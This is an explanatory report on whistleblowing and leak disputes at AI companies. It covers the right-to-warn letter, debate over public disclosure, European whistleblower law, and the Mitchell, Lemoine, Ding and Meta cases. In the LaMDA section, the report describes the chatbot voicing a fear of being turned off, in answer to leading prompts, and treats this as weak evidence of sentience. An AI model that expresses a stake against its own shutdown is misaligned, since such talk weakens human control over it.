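None of these channels provided the process the signers wanted. OpenAI described the hotline as a service for employees and contractors and did not mention former staff, regulators or an independent organisation. The committee consisted of directors and company leaders, and employees who attend question sessions or office hours are not anonymous. The channels might work well for people who trust the company's leaders, but the signers were mainly concerned about those who don't.

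In CNN's *OpenAI insiders’ open letter warns of ‘serious risks’* (2024), Ziegler replied to OpenAI that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments while it was under commercial pressure to move quickly. He said employees therefore needed a culture and processes that let them "speak out in targeted ways".

Google declined to comment to The New York Times, and neither Google nor Anthropic immediately responded to The Washington Post. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that her company had an anonymous hotline for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules for increasingly capable models. The hotline is narrower than the process the letter called for, since it might not cover a danger that the policy doesn't mention.

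The signers' best-known supporter was their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School, who had also advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. He approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story. Lessig told Roose that employees were "an important line of safety defense", and that companies would shut it down if they punished people for speaking. AIWI reports that he compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. In an article for CNN, he urged AI companies to adopt the principles. His main legal point was that whistleblower law usually protects only reports of illegal conduct. He was arguing for his clients, but this point fits the gaps in federal and California law at the time.

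### The complaint that the letter said too little

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, expected the signers to describe the dangers of AI. In *The Open Letter*, he complained that they wrote about regulations and non-disclosure agreements instead. He accepted that whistleblowers need protection, but found it "baffling" that people who believed AI was dangerous should worry about "a piece of paper they signed". He thought they should speak out and accept the consequences, and that they could write books if OpenAI took all their money.

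The letter mentions the dangers Hammond had in mind, including inequality, misinformation and loss of control, but only in a single sentence, and it gives no example from inside a company. His suggestion about books doesn't help much, because a confidentiality agreement applies to a book as well as to a newspaper interview. In a post on X that Bloomberg quotes, Hilton wrote that even after OpenAI's concessions, employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". Hammond's advice is also harder for current staff to follow than for people who have already left and found other work. No signer appears to have answered him directly.

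Casey Newton, a technology journalist, made a similar complaint with more sympathy in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). He recognised that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. But he thought that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to companies' products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for this, because the signers could have discussed products that were already public. They may have left such examples out to keep a letter to the whole industry from becoming an attack on OpenAI, which Nanda and Ziegler both wanted to avoid.

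Kokotajlo made one specific allegation in his interview with Roose. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major new models before release. He said he had been told that in 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft ran a test in India of a version of its Bing search engine that some OpenAI employees believed contained an unreleased GPT-4. When the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

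Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and Newton cited the denial as a reason to find the allegations disappointing. After the article came out, Microsoft looked again, and Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. The NZ Herald reprint still contains only the denial, so its readers could easily conclude that the group's one concrete example was false.

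## Releasing confidential risk information to the public as a last resort

The fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter would stop companies from punishing employees who give the public confidential information about risks when nothing else has worked. Even some people who wanted stronger whistleblower protection thought this was asking for too much. Saunders told Business Insider that two events at OpenAI led to the letter's four principles: the use of the exit agreements and the firing of a colleague, evidently Aschenbrenner, who had voiced concerns about safety and security.

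### What the rule requires

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signers set out the principle in four sentences. What an employee with a concern may do depends on the company's reporting process:

- If the company has no adequate anonymous process, she may take her concern to the public straight away.
- If it has one, she must use it first.
- If she has used it and it has failed, she may publish, and the company may not retaliate.

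In every case she should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

In June 2024 OpenAI had no process like the one the second principle describes, so this rule would have let its employees go directly to the public. The company could have ended that freedom by creating such a process.

The letter does not clearly protect employees who release confidential information when their company has no process for raising concerns. The promise not to retaliate covers people who publish "after other processes have failed". Employees without a process should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public", but their confidentiality agreements had already taken away most of that freedom. Because a concern is not the same thing as confidential information, a company's lawyer could argue that these employees may criticise the company but reveal nothing. The signers almost certainly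 meant to allow disclosure as well, since otherwise a company with no process would be safer from disclosure than one whose process had failed.

Unlike the third principle, the fourth has no exception for trade secrets. An employee could apparently publish a trade secret if no lesser disclosure were enough, which is a lot to ask a company to accept when its value depends on its methods.

Four of the rule's terms are undefined:

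- "Adequate". The process has to reach regulators, but it is unclear whether a regulator with no power over AI would be good enough, or an independent organisation that the company had picked itself.
- "Failed". There is no deadline. A board that ignores a report for a year has clearly failed, but a board that investigates and decides the employee is wrong will think its process has worked. She may still believe that it has made a terrible mistake.
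- "Risk-related". The signers' own examples run from inequality to human extinction, so almost any complaint about an AI product might qualify.
- "Unnecessarily". Telling the public that a danger exists takes much less confidential information than proving it.

The letter does not say who would settle these questions. In practice the employee would decide whether to publish, and the company would then decide whether she had met the conditions. A court could overrule the company only if the promise were legally binding, for example because it was in her employment contract. Before anyone published, the independent organisation could certify that a process had failed, but the signers did not propose this.

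### Joshua Achiam's objections

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signers, in posts that Zvi reproduces, that they were making "a serious error". He agreed that most professions that manage risks end up with some protection for whistleblowers. He also thought public discussion of AGI risk was critically important, but he opposed releasing confidential information.

Achiam wrote that such a release "can be outright dangerous" however good the intentions behind it. This is hard to dispute, and the signers had partly conceded it by ruling out unnecessary releases. Hilton, in posts that do not mention Achiam, asked for protection only for people who disclose concerns "responsibly". But neither limit specifies what an engineer should leave out, and someone who is frightened or angry may judge badly.

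Hilton accepted some danger because silence can be dangerous too. An employee may discover that the company has broken a safety commitment but have no anonymous way to report anything short of a crime. Achiam thought a policy limited to discussions of risk "without confidential material" would have been enough. Such a policy would protect someone who calls the company reckless, but not someone who reveals that it skipped a test it had promised to run. Saunders (2024) wanted the public to know about more than broken promises. He told the Senate that AI companies' test results must be shared, and that the public and scientists must help decide how to handle technology that "imposes significant risks on everyone".

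Achiam also argued that the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", which he called "obviously crazy". As Zvi summarises their posts, Saunders and Ziegler answered that the goal was a reporting procedure that people would actually use. Once a company had one, an employee could no longer rely on her own judgement alone. She would have to report first and give the procedure a chance to work.

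This is a good answer for a company with an adequate process. At a company without one, Achiam's description is close to the truth, because the employee alone decides how serious the danger is and which details the public needs. Even with a process, the employee would be the first to judge whether it had failed.

His last objection concerned trust between colleagues. He said lab leaders had long let staff voice worries about AGI in public as much as they liked, provided the staff kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers claimed a right to disrupt a launch or attack it afterwards, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

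Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this did not have to happen. Colleagues had invited her to launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay or stop a launch, but trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a product team can welcome someone who may say no. But she was describing objections made inside the company. A colleague who might call a newspaper is more of a threat, so Achiam could still be right about that colleague.

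Zvi doubted that confidentiality was the only condition, because OpenAI's employees did not behave in public as if they could say what they liked. Aschenbrenner's account supports this doubt. He said OpenAI warned him about a memo he had sent to its board and later held his conversations about government policy against him. If so, staff could lose the company's trust without revealing secrets to outsiders.

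### Breaking the rules and accepting the consequences

Zvi rejected the charge that the fourth principle gave employees carte blanche, but still thought it would do more harm than good if fully implemented. He did not think any promise not to retaliate was credible, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He wanted companies to adopt the other three principles and employees to follow an honour system, under which they would break confidence in an extreme emergency and "take the consequences". Others could decide afterwards whether to soften them. He described this as a duty to warn instead of a right to warn, and admitted that he would ideally like something better.

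He still thought it "highly reasonable" to ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue or blacklist people who release confidential risk information as a last resort. He also wanted a regulator that could receive such information in private, so that fewer people would have to decide whether to go public.

The personal sacrifice has some value, because someone who gives up a career to publish a warning is probably sincere, and someone tempted to leak out of irritation may think again. But the size of the sacrifice depends more on the employee's circumstances than on the danger. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose about $1.7 million. Saunders told TIME that he might never be able to access vested equity worth millions because he gave it an interview. A colleague with less money, or with a visa tied to her job, might stay silent about a much greater danger.

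An honour system also discourages warnings about uncertain dangers. An engineer might correctly estimate that a planned release has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster. The public would want to know, but nine times out of ten nothing would happen and she would have lost her job over a false alarm. Many warnings about AI are like hers, because nobody can be sure what a new model will do. Zvi discourages such warnings further by insisting that anyone who breaks confidence "had better be right".

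Zvi's system would also give companies little reason to change. Under the fourth principle, a company without a reporting process risks disclosures that it has promised not to punish, so it has a motive to create one. Under Zvi's system, the employee faces consequences for speaking whether or not the company has a process. He recognised that OpenAI probably would not create one unless it faced consequences for failing to, and he looked to outside pressure and a government system to provide them. Until they do, his position leaves most of the incentive problem unsolved.

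The later careers of the letter's signers are only weak evidence of what would happen to someone who published company secrets, because the letter contained none. According to AIWI, Neel Nanda, who signed by name, still works at Google DeepMind, and Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

### Tests in European law

In Europe, judges can decide whether a punishment was fair, a more formal version of the mercy Zvi hoped for. Their test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office dismissed Iacob Guja from its press department after he gave a newspaper letters suggesting that the deputy speaker of parliament had pressured prosecutors over a case against four police officers.

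The court held that an employee should first go to a superior or another competent body, and could go to the public "as a last resort" only where this was "clearly impracticable". Neither Moldovan law nor the office's own rules provided a way to report misconduct, and the Prosecutor General had known about the deputy speaker's letter for about six months without showing any sign of acting on it. The court therefore accepted that even a disclosure to a newspaper could be justified. It ruled unanimously that Guja's dismissal had violated his freedom of expression and awarded him €10,000 in damages.

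Guja was in much the same position as an AI employee whose company has no adequate process. However, the lack of a channel did not settle his case by itself, because the court weighed six things:

- whether he had another way to report the problem
- how much the public interest required the information
- whether the information was authentic
- how much harm the disclosure did to the employer
- whether he acted in good faith
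- how severe the punishment was

The court refined these criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023, available on the legal database BAILII). Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The tax practices the documents showed were legal in Luxembourg. PwC dismissed him and a criminal court fined him €1,000. A chamber of the court first ruled against him by five votes to two, but the Grand Chamber ruled for him by twelve to five.

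The judges thought it pointless to expect Halet to ask his managers to stop something that was legal and part of their normal business. An employee may then go straight outside the company, to the media if necessary. That part of the reasoning fits AI companies well, because a decision to release a risky model is often legal and normal business too. But the public interest carries less weight when conduct is merely controversial than when it is reprehensible or unlawful. Judges must also count all the harm a disclosure does, including to third parties and the public. Achiam's worry about dangerous information would therefore matter a great deal, and could defeat an employee's claim even if her company had no reporting process.

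Article 15 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects a person who goes public after reporting to a public authority if nobody took appropriate action in time, whether or not she told her employer first. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months of that acknowledgment. An authority must respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

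Article 15 also lets her go straight to the public if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is involved in the breach.

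In a note on a compromise draft, the Council of the European Union (2019) explains why the directive encourages internal reports without requiring them. Such reports help resolve risks early and spare companies unjustified damage to their reputation, but the right channel depends on the case, so the whistleblower should be able to choose.

| Question | Right-to-warn letter | EU directive | European Court of Human Rights |
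|---|---|---|---|
| What can the disclosure be about? | Anything "risk-related" | Acts in listed areas that break EU law or defeat its purpose | Unlawful or reprehensible conduct and, with less weight, controversial matters |
| When has an earlier report failed? | Not defined | No appropriate action within three months, or up to six for an authority | When no other effective remedy is available on the facts |
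| When can an employee skip other channels? | When no adequate process exists | Danger to the public interest, or good reason to distrust the authority | When channels are missing or unreliable, retaliation is likely, or the problem is the employer's normal business |
| How sure must she be? | Not stated | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | She must check it as carefully as circumstances allow, but an honest mistake need not cost her protection |
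| How much can she reveal? | Nothing confidential "unnecessarily" | What she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach | The public interest must outweigh all the harm |
| Does her motive matter? | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Who decides? | Not stated | A national court or other authority | National courts, then the European court |

The European Union's directive also makes it lawful to disclose trade secrets if the disclosure meets its conditions. Companies cannot use a contract to make employees give up this protection. People who knowingly publish false information can be penalized, which partly addresses the fear that whistleblowers could say anything they liked.

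The letter is broader than the directive because it covers dangers that no law addresses and requires an anonymous process. The directive lets each country decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, though it protects people who report anonymously and are later identified.

Neither set of European rules would help an OpenAI employee in California. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and British courts must take account of the Strasbourg rulings, but Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law.

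### Telling a newspaper about the 2023 breach

One hypothetical case is an OpenAI employee who learned at the April 2023 staff meeting that a hacker had stolen discussions of model design, and who told a newspaper a week later. The case tests what the letter's fourth principle would have allowed, since the letter did not yet exist and OpenAI has never said that it accepts the principle.

OpenAI had no adequate process for raising concerns in April 2023, and even its hotline did not open until March 2024. The employee could therefore have gone directly to the newspaper. Telling the board first would have achieved little because the executives had already informed it. Her concern was probably risk-related, since *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticizes companies for not telling the public how adequate their protective measures are. OpenAI could reply that the theft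 of the discussions had hurt nobody, but the letter does not require any particular level of harm.

She would have needed to reveal some confidential facts: that a breach had happened, roughly what the hacker had reached, and that OpenAI had told neither the public nor the FBI. The newspaper would not have needed the stolen discussions or the hacker's method. The New York Times kept to roughly these limits in 2024. A week after the meeting, though, OpenAI might not yet have fixed the weakness, and even mentioning "internal messaging systems" could have shown another hacker where to look. A careful employee would have waited until she knew the weakness was fixed.

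On these facts the letter would probably have protected her, and it would not have required her to contact the FBI first. This is a weakness in the rule, because a confidential report to the FBI would have dealt with OpenAI's least defensible decision at much less risk.

If this had happened at a company in the EU, she would normally have had to report to an authority first to be protected under Article 15. She would also have needed reasonable grounds to think the matter fell within the directive. The directive covers data protection and the security of information systems, and employees' messages contain personal data, so she might have had an argument. If her only complaint was that the executives should have called the police, she might have had no protection however long she waited.

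If the directive applied and she reported the breach on 1 May 2023, the authority would have had until about 1 August to act, or 1 November in a justified case. Without appropriate action by then, she could have gone to a newspaper about eight months before the Times published its report. She might have argued for going sooner because the theft of secrets can't be reversed, but publicity could not undo that damage. She would have had a stronger case if the system was still open to attack, although that is also when publicity would have been most dangerous.

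### Aschenbrenner's document

Aschenbrenner sent his brainstorming document to three outside researchers for comments. The fourth principle would not have covered him, because it protects only employees who "publicly share" information.

The third principle comes closer to covering Aschenbrenner's disclosure, since it also lets employees take concerns to an independent organisation. The three researchers he sent the document to were not an organisation, though it would be odd if he could release the information to the public but not to them. He would also have had to show that he was raising a concern, but by his own account he wanted feedback on his ideas. The disputed line about AGI and preparedness could count as a concern, and it was hardly a trade secret. Under the letter's principles, he would have had a reasonable argument for sending the document, but no clear right to do so.

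The European Union's whistleblower directive would have given Aschenbrenner less protection. It defines an internal report as one made within the organisation, an external report as one made to a competent authority, and a public disclosure as putting information in the public domain. Aschenbrenner shared a document privately with three outsiders, which fits none of these definitions. He also did not claim that the document revealed a breach of any law.

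His security memo is different because he sent it to the board, which the third principle would have explicitly allowed. If OpenAI warned him for sending it and later fired him partly because of that warning, a company that had accepted the letter would have broken its promise by doing the same, even if it was entitled to object to the other document.

Under the directive, the memo could have counted as an internal report if Aschenbrenner reasonably believed that it revealed an actual or likely breach of EU law. This is uncertain because weak security does not always break the law. But once an employee shows that he made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". OpenAI would then have needed to produce evidence such as the HR warning and the file that opened its investigation. As things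 stand, the lack of those records makes it harder for outsiders to judge Aschenbrenner's claim but does not weaken OpenAI's position in court.

### How much to withhold

An employee who decides to go public has to choose how much to reveal. Others need enough detail to judge whether she is right, but too much can help an attacker.

Kokotajlo's allegation about Bing shows that a warning can be specific without being dangerous. He gave enough detail for Microsoft to check and eventually confirm the test, but nothing that would have helped anyone build a model. Saunders's Senate testimony about OpenAI's security was too general to help anyone break in, but also too general for anyone outside the company to check.

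The right balance depends on the subject:

| Subject of the warning | What to withhold | What to publish | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected model weights | The weights, passwords and storage locations | Which model was exposed, for how long, and to roughly how many people | An auditor examines the company's access records |
| An exploitable security flaw | The steps needed to use it | When the company learned of it and whether it has fixed it | A security specialist tests it in confidence |
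| A dangerous ability found in testing | The prompts and methods that produced it | Which kind of test the model failed and whether the company still plans to release it | An independent evaluator repeats the test |
| A risky training method | Code and design details | The safety commitment that the method breaks | Reporters question the company and other staff |

A public warning would probably never require publishing a model's weights. Publishing them would prove that someone could take them, but access records could prove the same thing, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Design details are also rarely necessary, because the public can understand that a company broke a promise without knowing how its model works.

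Security flaws are harder, because describing one is usually dangerous until the company repairs it. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. An AI employee could do something similar by announcing that a serious flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. If the company never repaired the flaw, she would still have only bad options, but publishing instructions for stealing a model would be very hard to defend under any of these tests.

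Documents make a warning more convincing, and an AI lab employee need not publish them in full. A reporter can read an internal test report and print only its conclusion. According to the judgment on BAILII, the judges in Halet's case valued the tax returns partly because any taxpayer could understand them, but they also considered the possible harm to the companies named in them. The employee could black out technical methods and the names of customers and colleagues, but leave the finding and its date.

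She could also publish a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code calculated from its exact contents. If the report later came out in court or before a legislature, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the document had not changed. This would show that she had not rewritten the report after the company replied, but not that it was accurate.

The details that let others check a warning can also identify the person who gave it, so an employee who wants to remain anonymous may need someone else to read the evidence and vouch for it. The independent organisation that the right-to-warn letter's signers wanted could do this well, but an employee whose company has no reporting process would have to find a lawyer or reporter she trusts.

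## Google's dismissals of Margaret Mitchell and Blake Lemoine

Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021 and Blake Lemoine in July 2022. Both worked on AI ethics and had criticised the company. Google said both had broken its rules on handling information. Those rules have a real purpose, as in June 2022, the month Google suspended Lemoine, another of its engineers was copying trade secrets while discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up.

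### Mitchell's search for evidence

Mitchell and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In December 2020 Gebru left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Thousands of employees protested.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's handling of the matter. In January, just after chief executive Sundar Pichai met leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted that a company that kept alienating Black women could try to undo the damage or "try to find more Black people to like" it. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quoted the tweet.

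She also used an automated script to look for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Reports from January 2021, based on an unnamed source, specify that she was searching her own messages. Android Central's *Google fires another AI Ethics lead while promising to do better* (2021) describes a search of thousands of files in corporate email, which might suggest that she had accessed other people's accounts. The Vibes' *Google fires another lead AI ethics researcher* (2021) attributes a similar account of her purpose to Google, so the two sides may not have disagreed much about why she did it.

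On 19 January Gebru tweeted that Mitchell had lost access to Google's corporate network and that Google had told her to expect this to last at least a few days. Google told Fortune (2021) that its systems had locked Mitchell's account automatically after detecting that the account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". The lockout lasted a month. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It told her in an email to her personal address, according to a tweet by Gebru reproduced in The Next Web (2021).

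Google said a review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell announced her firing on Twitter but did not respond to Reuters (Dave and Dastin, 2021). Two weeks earlier, she had posted an email linking Gebru's firing to sexism and discrimination, which she said she sent to Google's press office on the day she lost access. Her public statements at the time were mainly about Google's treatment of Gebru, not the files.

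Google's description of the files is compatible with Mitchell's reported purpose. Emails about how managers treated a colleague would naturally contain private information about other employees, and a script that collects messages in bulk could easily pick up business documents too. Mitchell may therefore have had a good reason to search and still have taken far more than she needed.

Google did not say publicly who controlled the external accounts. Sending evidence to a lawyer or to her own private address would be much easier for Mitchell to defend than sending it to a reporter. An employee who expects to lose her work account has an obvious reason to copy evidence first, and Mitchell did lose hers abruptly. But if she had sued, a court could have ordered Google to preserve and hand over the relevant emails. When an employee copies documents for a discrimination claim, American courts consider,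 among other things, how she got them, who received them, and whether she could have preserved them in another way.

If Google described the lock accurately, the lock is some evidence against pretext, because software that reacts to thousands of outgoing files would presumably have reacted to any employee's. But Google's managers, who knew who Mitchell was, then spent a month deciding what to do. Alex Hanna, a colleague who worked closely with both women, accused Google of running a "smear campaign" against them, according to The Guardian (2021). Google did not immediately comment on that accusation.

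Google fired Mitchell at an awkward time for the company. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that Google had just put Marian Croak in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, and that the day before the firing it told employees it would adjust its policies on diversity and research. Mitchell's team had asked for Gebru to be reinstated at a higher level. Google may have wanted to end the dispute, or the review may simply have finished that week. Records of how Google treated other employees who sent thousands of files outside the company would be better evidence of its motive than the timing.

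Unlike most of the other cases, Mitchell's involved a search for evidence of discrimination rather than of danger from an AI system, so the right-to-warn letter's principles would not have covered it. But federal and California law already forbid employers to punish people for opposing discrimination. This put her in a stronger legal position than an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe, although neither law gives employees a general right to copy company files.

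### Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. He tested LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a conversational AI system that Google had not released. After exchanging thousands of messages with it, he concluded that it was sentient, meaning it had experiences and feelings.

He told a wide range of people:

- **Google's executives.** The Washington Post reported in June 2022 that he and a collaborator had presented their evidence to the company. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, looked into it and rejected it.
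- **A lawyer.** Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked him to find it an attorney and that he had only made the introduction, according to Lodewick (2022), in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*.
- **Congress.** He spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about conduct at Google that he considered unethical, The Washington Post reported. He told The New York Times that he had also given documents to a US senator's office, which he said contained evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology.
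- **The public.** On 11 June, the day of The Washington Post's story, he published a long conversation with LaMDA on the blogging site Medium.

Google suspended Lemoine before he published the conversation. On 6 June he wrote on Medium that he was on paid leave "in connection to an investigation of AI ethics concerns I was raising", as CNN (2022) reported. He expected to lose his job soon. *Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Reached Sentience* attributes the suspension to a breach of a confidentiality policy. The breach most likely concerned what he had already told outsiders. By his account, he went to the senator's office the day before Google suspended him.

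Google fired Lemoine on 22 July, saying that despite long discussions he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the need to safeguard product information. "Persistently" implies more than one violation. Publishing the conversation was probably one of them, but Google did not list them in its statement, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to his contacts with Congress.

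### The evidence that LaMDA was sentient

Google called Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient "wholly unfounded" and said that the system had been through 11 reviews. The number of reviews is less relevant than it sounds, because they assessed whether LaMDA met Google's AI principles, not whether it was conscious, and no accepted test of consciousness exists.

Lemoine's evidence was weak, though. In the published conversation, LaMDA produced a description of a deep fear of being turned off, which Lemoine's questions had invited. A language model learns to continue text written by people, who often describe such fears, so it can produce a moving answer whether or not it feels anything. Lemoine also joined several sessions together and edited some of his own prompts, which made the conversation easier to read but harder to evaluate. He disclosed these changes and said he had not edited LaMDA's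 replies.

Lemoine also said in an interview that LaMDA was racist and biased (Prater, 2022, *Google's AI chatbot*). Google could have tested this claim far more easily than his claim that LaMDA was sentient, because researchers can measure bias by giving a model many similar prompts that mention different groups and comparing the answers. The bias claim was also much closer to the ordinary work of an AI ethics team, but the sentience claim got most of the attention.

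Gebru and Mitchell said they had warned Google that people could come to believe this kind of technology was sentient. Lemoine's experience supports their warning even if LaMDA felt nothing, because he came to believe it was sentient despite being an experienced engineer who knew how such systems worked. Google was about to offer chatbots to millions of people, so it had good reason to be interested in what happened to him.

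### Whether he could raise it

Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but that alone did not entitle Google to fire him for his claims. Whistleblower laws often protect employees who are reasonably mistaken. Without that protection, few people would report a danger before they could prove it.

Google says Lemoine was free to raise his concerns inside the company. In a statement reproduced by TechPowerUp, it said it had reviewed them extensively, spent many months explaining why it disagreed, and regarded these discussions as part of an "open culture". In his post of 6 June, Lemoine described a less friendly response, saying the concerns themselves had led to an investigation. Senior people did hear him out, though, which many employees with an unusual theory could not expect.

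According to TechPowerUp, Lemoine defended publishing his conversation with LaMDA by saying he was sharing a discussion with a coworker. This defence assumes that LaMDA was something like a colleague, which was the point in dispute. Even if it was, the defence is weak, because when two human engineers discuss an unreleased product, neither is free to publish what the other said about it.

The harm to Google's business was probably small. Google had published a research paper on LaMDA that January, and a competitor would have learned much more from the paper than from Lemoine's conversation. Google could still reasonably want to decide when the public first saw how an unreleased product behaved. If this had been his only disclosure, Google would have had a stronger case for a warning than for dismissal.

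The 2024 right-to-warn letter, whose signatories included one current and one former Google DeepMind employee, would not clearly have protected Lemoine. Its third principle would let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public as long as trade secrets are protected, and the conversation he published contained little that would help anyone build a model. But the letter is about harm that AI might cause, which fits his claim about bias better than his main concern, harm to an AI.

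The fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter would protect employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Google had considered Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and rejected it, and the letter does not say whether a rejection counts as a failure. An outside panel with experts on both consciousness and language models would probably have rejected the claim too, but its answer could have been more credible than that of Google's executives, who had an interest in the product.

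Lemoine's approach to the senator's office raises a more serious legal issue. California's main whistleblower statute would be unlikely to have covered a claim that a chatbot was sentient, because no law forbids a company to own one. But religious discrimination is often illegal. If Lemoine reasonably believed that his documents revealed a violation, he might have had some protection, although it is not obvious that a single senator's office counts as a government agency under the statute. If Google suspended him for contacting that office, the suspension would be much harder to defend than a penalty for publishing product information. Neither side has released the records that would settle this.

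### Linwei Ding and the theft of trade secrets

Linwei Ding began uploading Google's confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. By April 2023 he had taken more than two thousand pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

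By early 2023 he was also setting up his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to make a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Google's systems reportedly locked Mitchell's account as soon as they detected a large transfer, but Ding went unnoticed for much longer. Prosecutors said in the original indictment that he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google found the main uploads only after he resigned, when it searched his network activity history. Automatic controls that look for bulk transfers tend to catch people who aren't hiding what they do, and a thief has more reason to hide it than an employee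 gathering evidence for a complaint.

A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* reports that the case later grew to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that the theft will do so. At the trial in January 2026, his lawyer argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating breaches of Google's rules for employees as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "That is not a crime." The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker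 Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions that August, despite some evidence of a state connection. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power. In his ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

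Before sentencing, the defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises the argument that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding had intended one. His lawyers also cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company going. According to Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), Chhabria thought the guideline range of zero to six months was too low for the offence. He imposed a prison term one day short of a year and two years of supervised release.

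That October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, which China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor), and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions law applies to significant theft of American trade secrets, so the government could use it even though the espionage convictions had been thrown out.

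The proven damage was therefore modest, but Ding had the files for months before anyone stopped him. A more capable thief, or one with a well-funded buyer, could have done much more with them. This gives Google a good reason to control where its documents go, whatever an employee says about her motives.

Criminal law takes account of motive. Under the federal trade-secret theft statute used against Ding, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and that he intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Mitchell's reported search for evidence of discrimination and Lemoine's attempt to win recognition for a chatbot look nothing like that. Google made no such distinction in its public statements about either of them, so an employee could break the same kind of rule as Ding without doing anything comparable.

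## Leak dismissals at Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab

In February 2025 Meta announced it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information, which it said broke its rules "no matter the intent". In that case and in several disputes at xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, the alleged leaks seem to have mostly involved products, plans or technology that rivals might want. As far as the public record shows, nobody involved was trying to warn about dangerous AI. The cases give some idea of how companies enforce secrecy when safety is not in dispute.

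### Meta's warnings and dismissals

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained about leaks at a staff meeting on 30 January 2025. "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?" he said, according to a recording that 404 Media obtained. He told employees that Meta had changed the meeting's question-and-answer session because of the leaks.

Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, then warned staff in a memo that Meta would take "appropriate action, including termination" against leakers, and said it had recently dismissed some. Someone promptly leaked the memo to The Verge (Fortune, 2025). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, also spoke to employees about a "tremendous number of leaks" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*). His comment that the company was making progress in catching people also reached The Verge.

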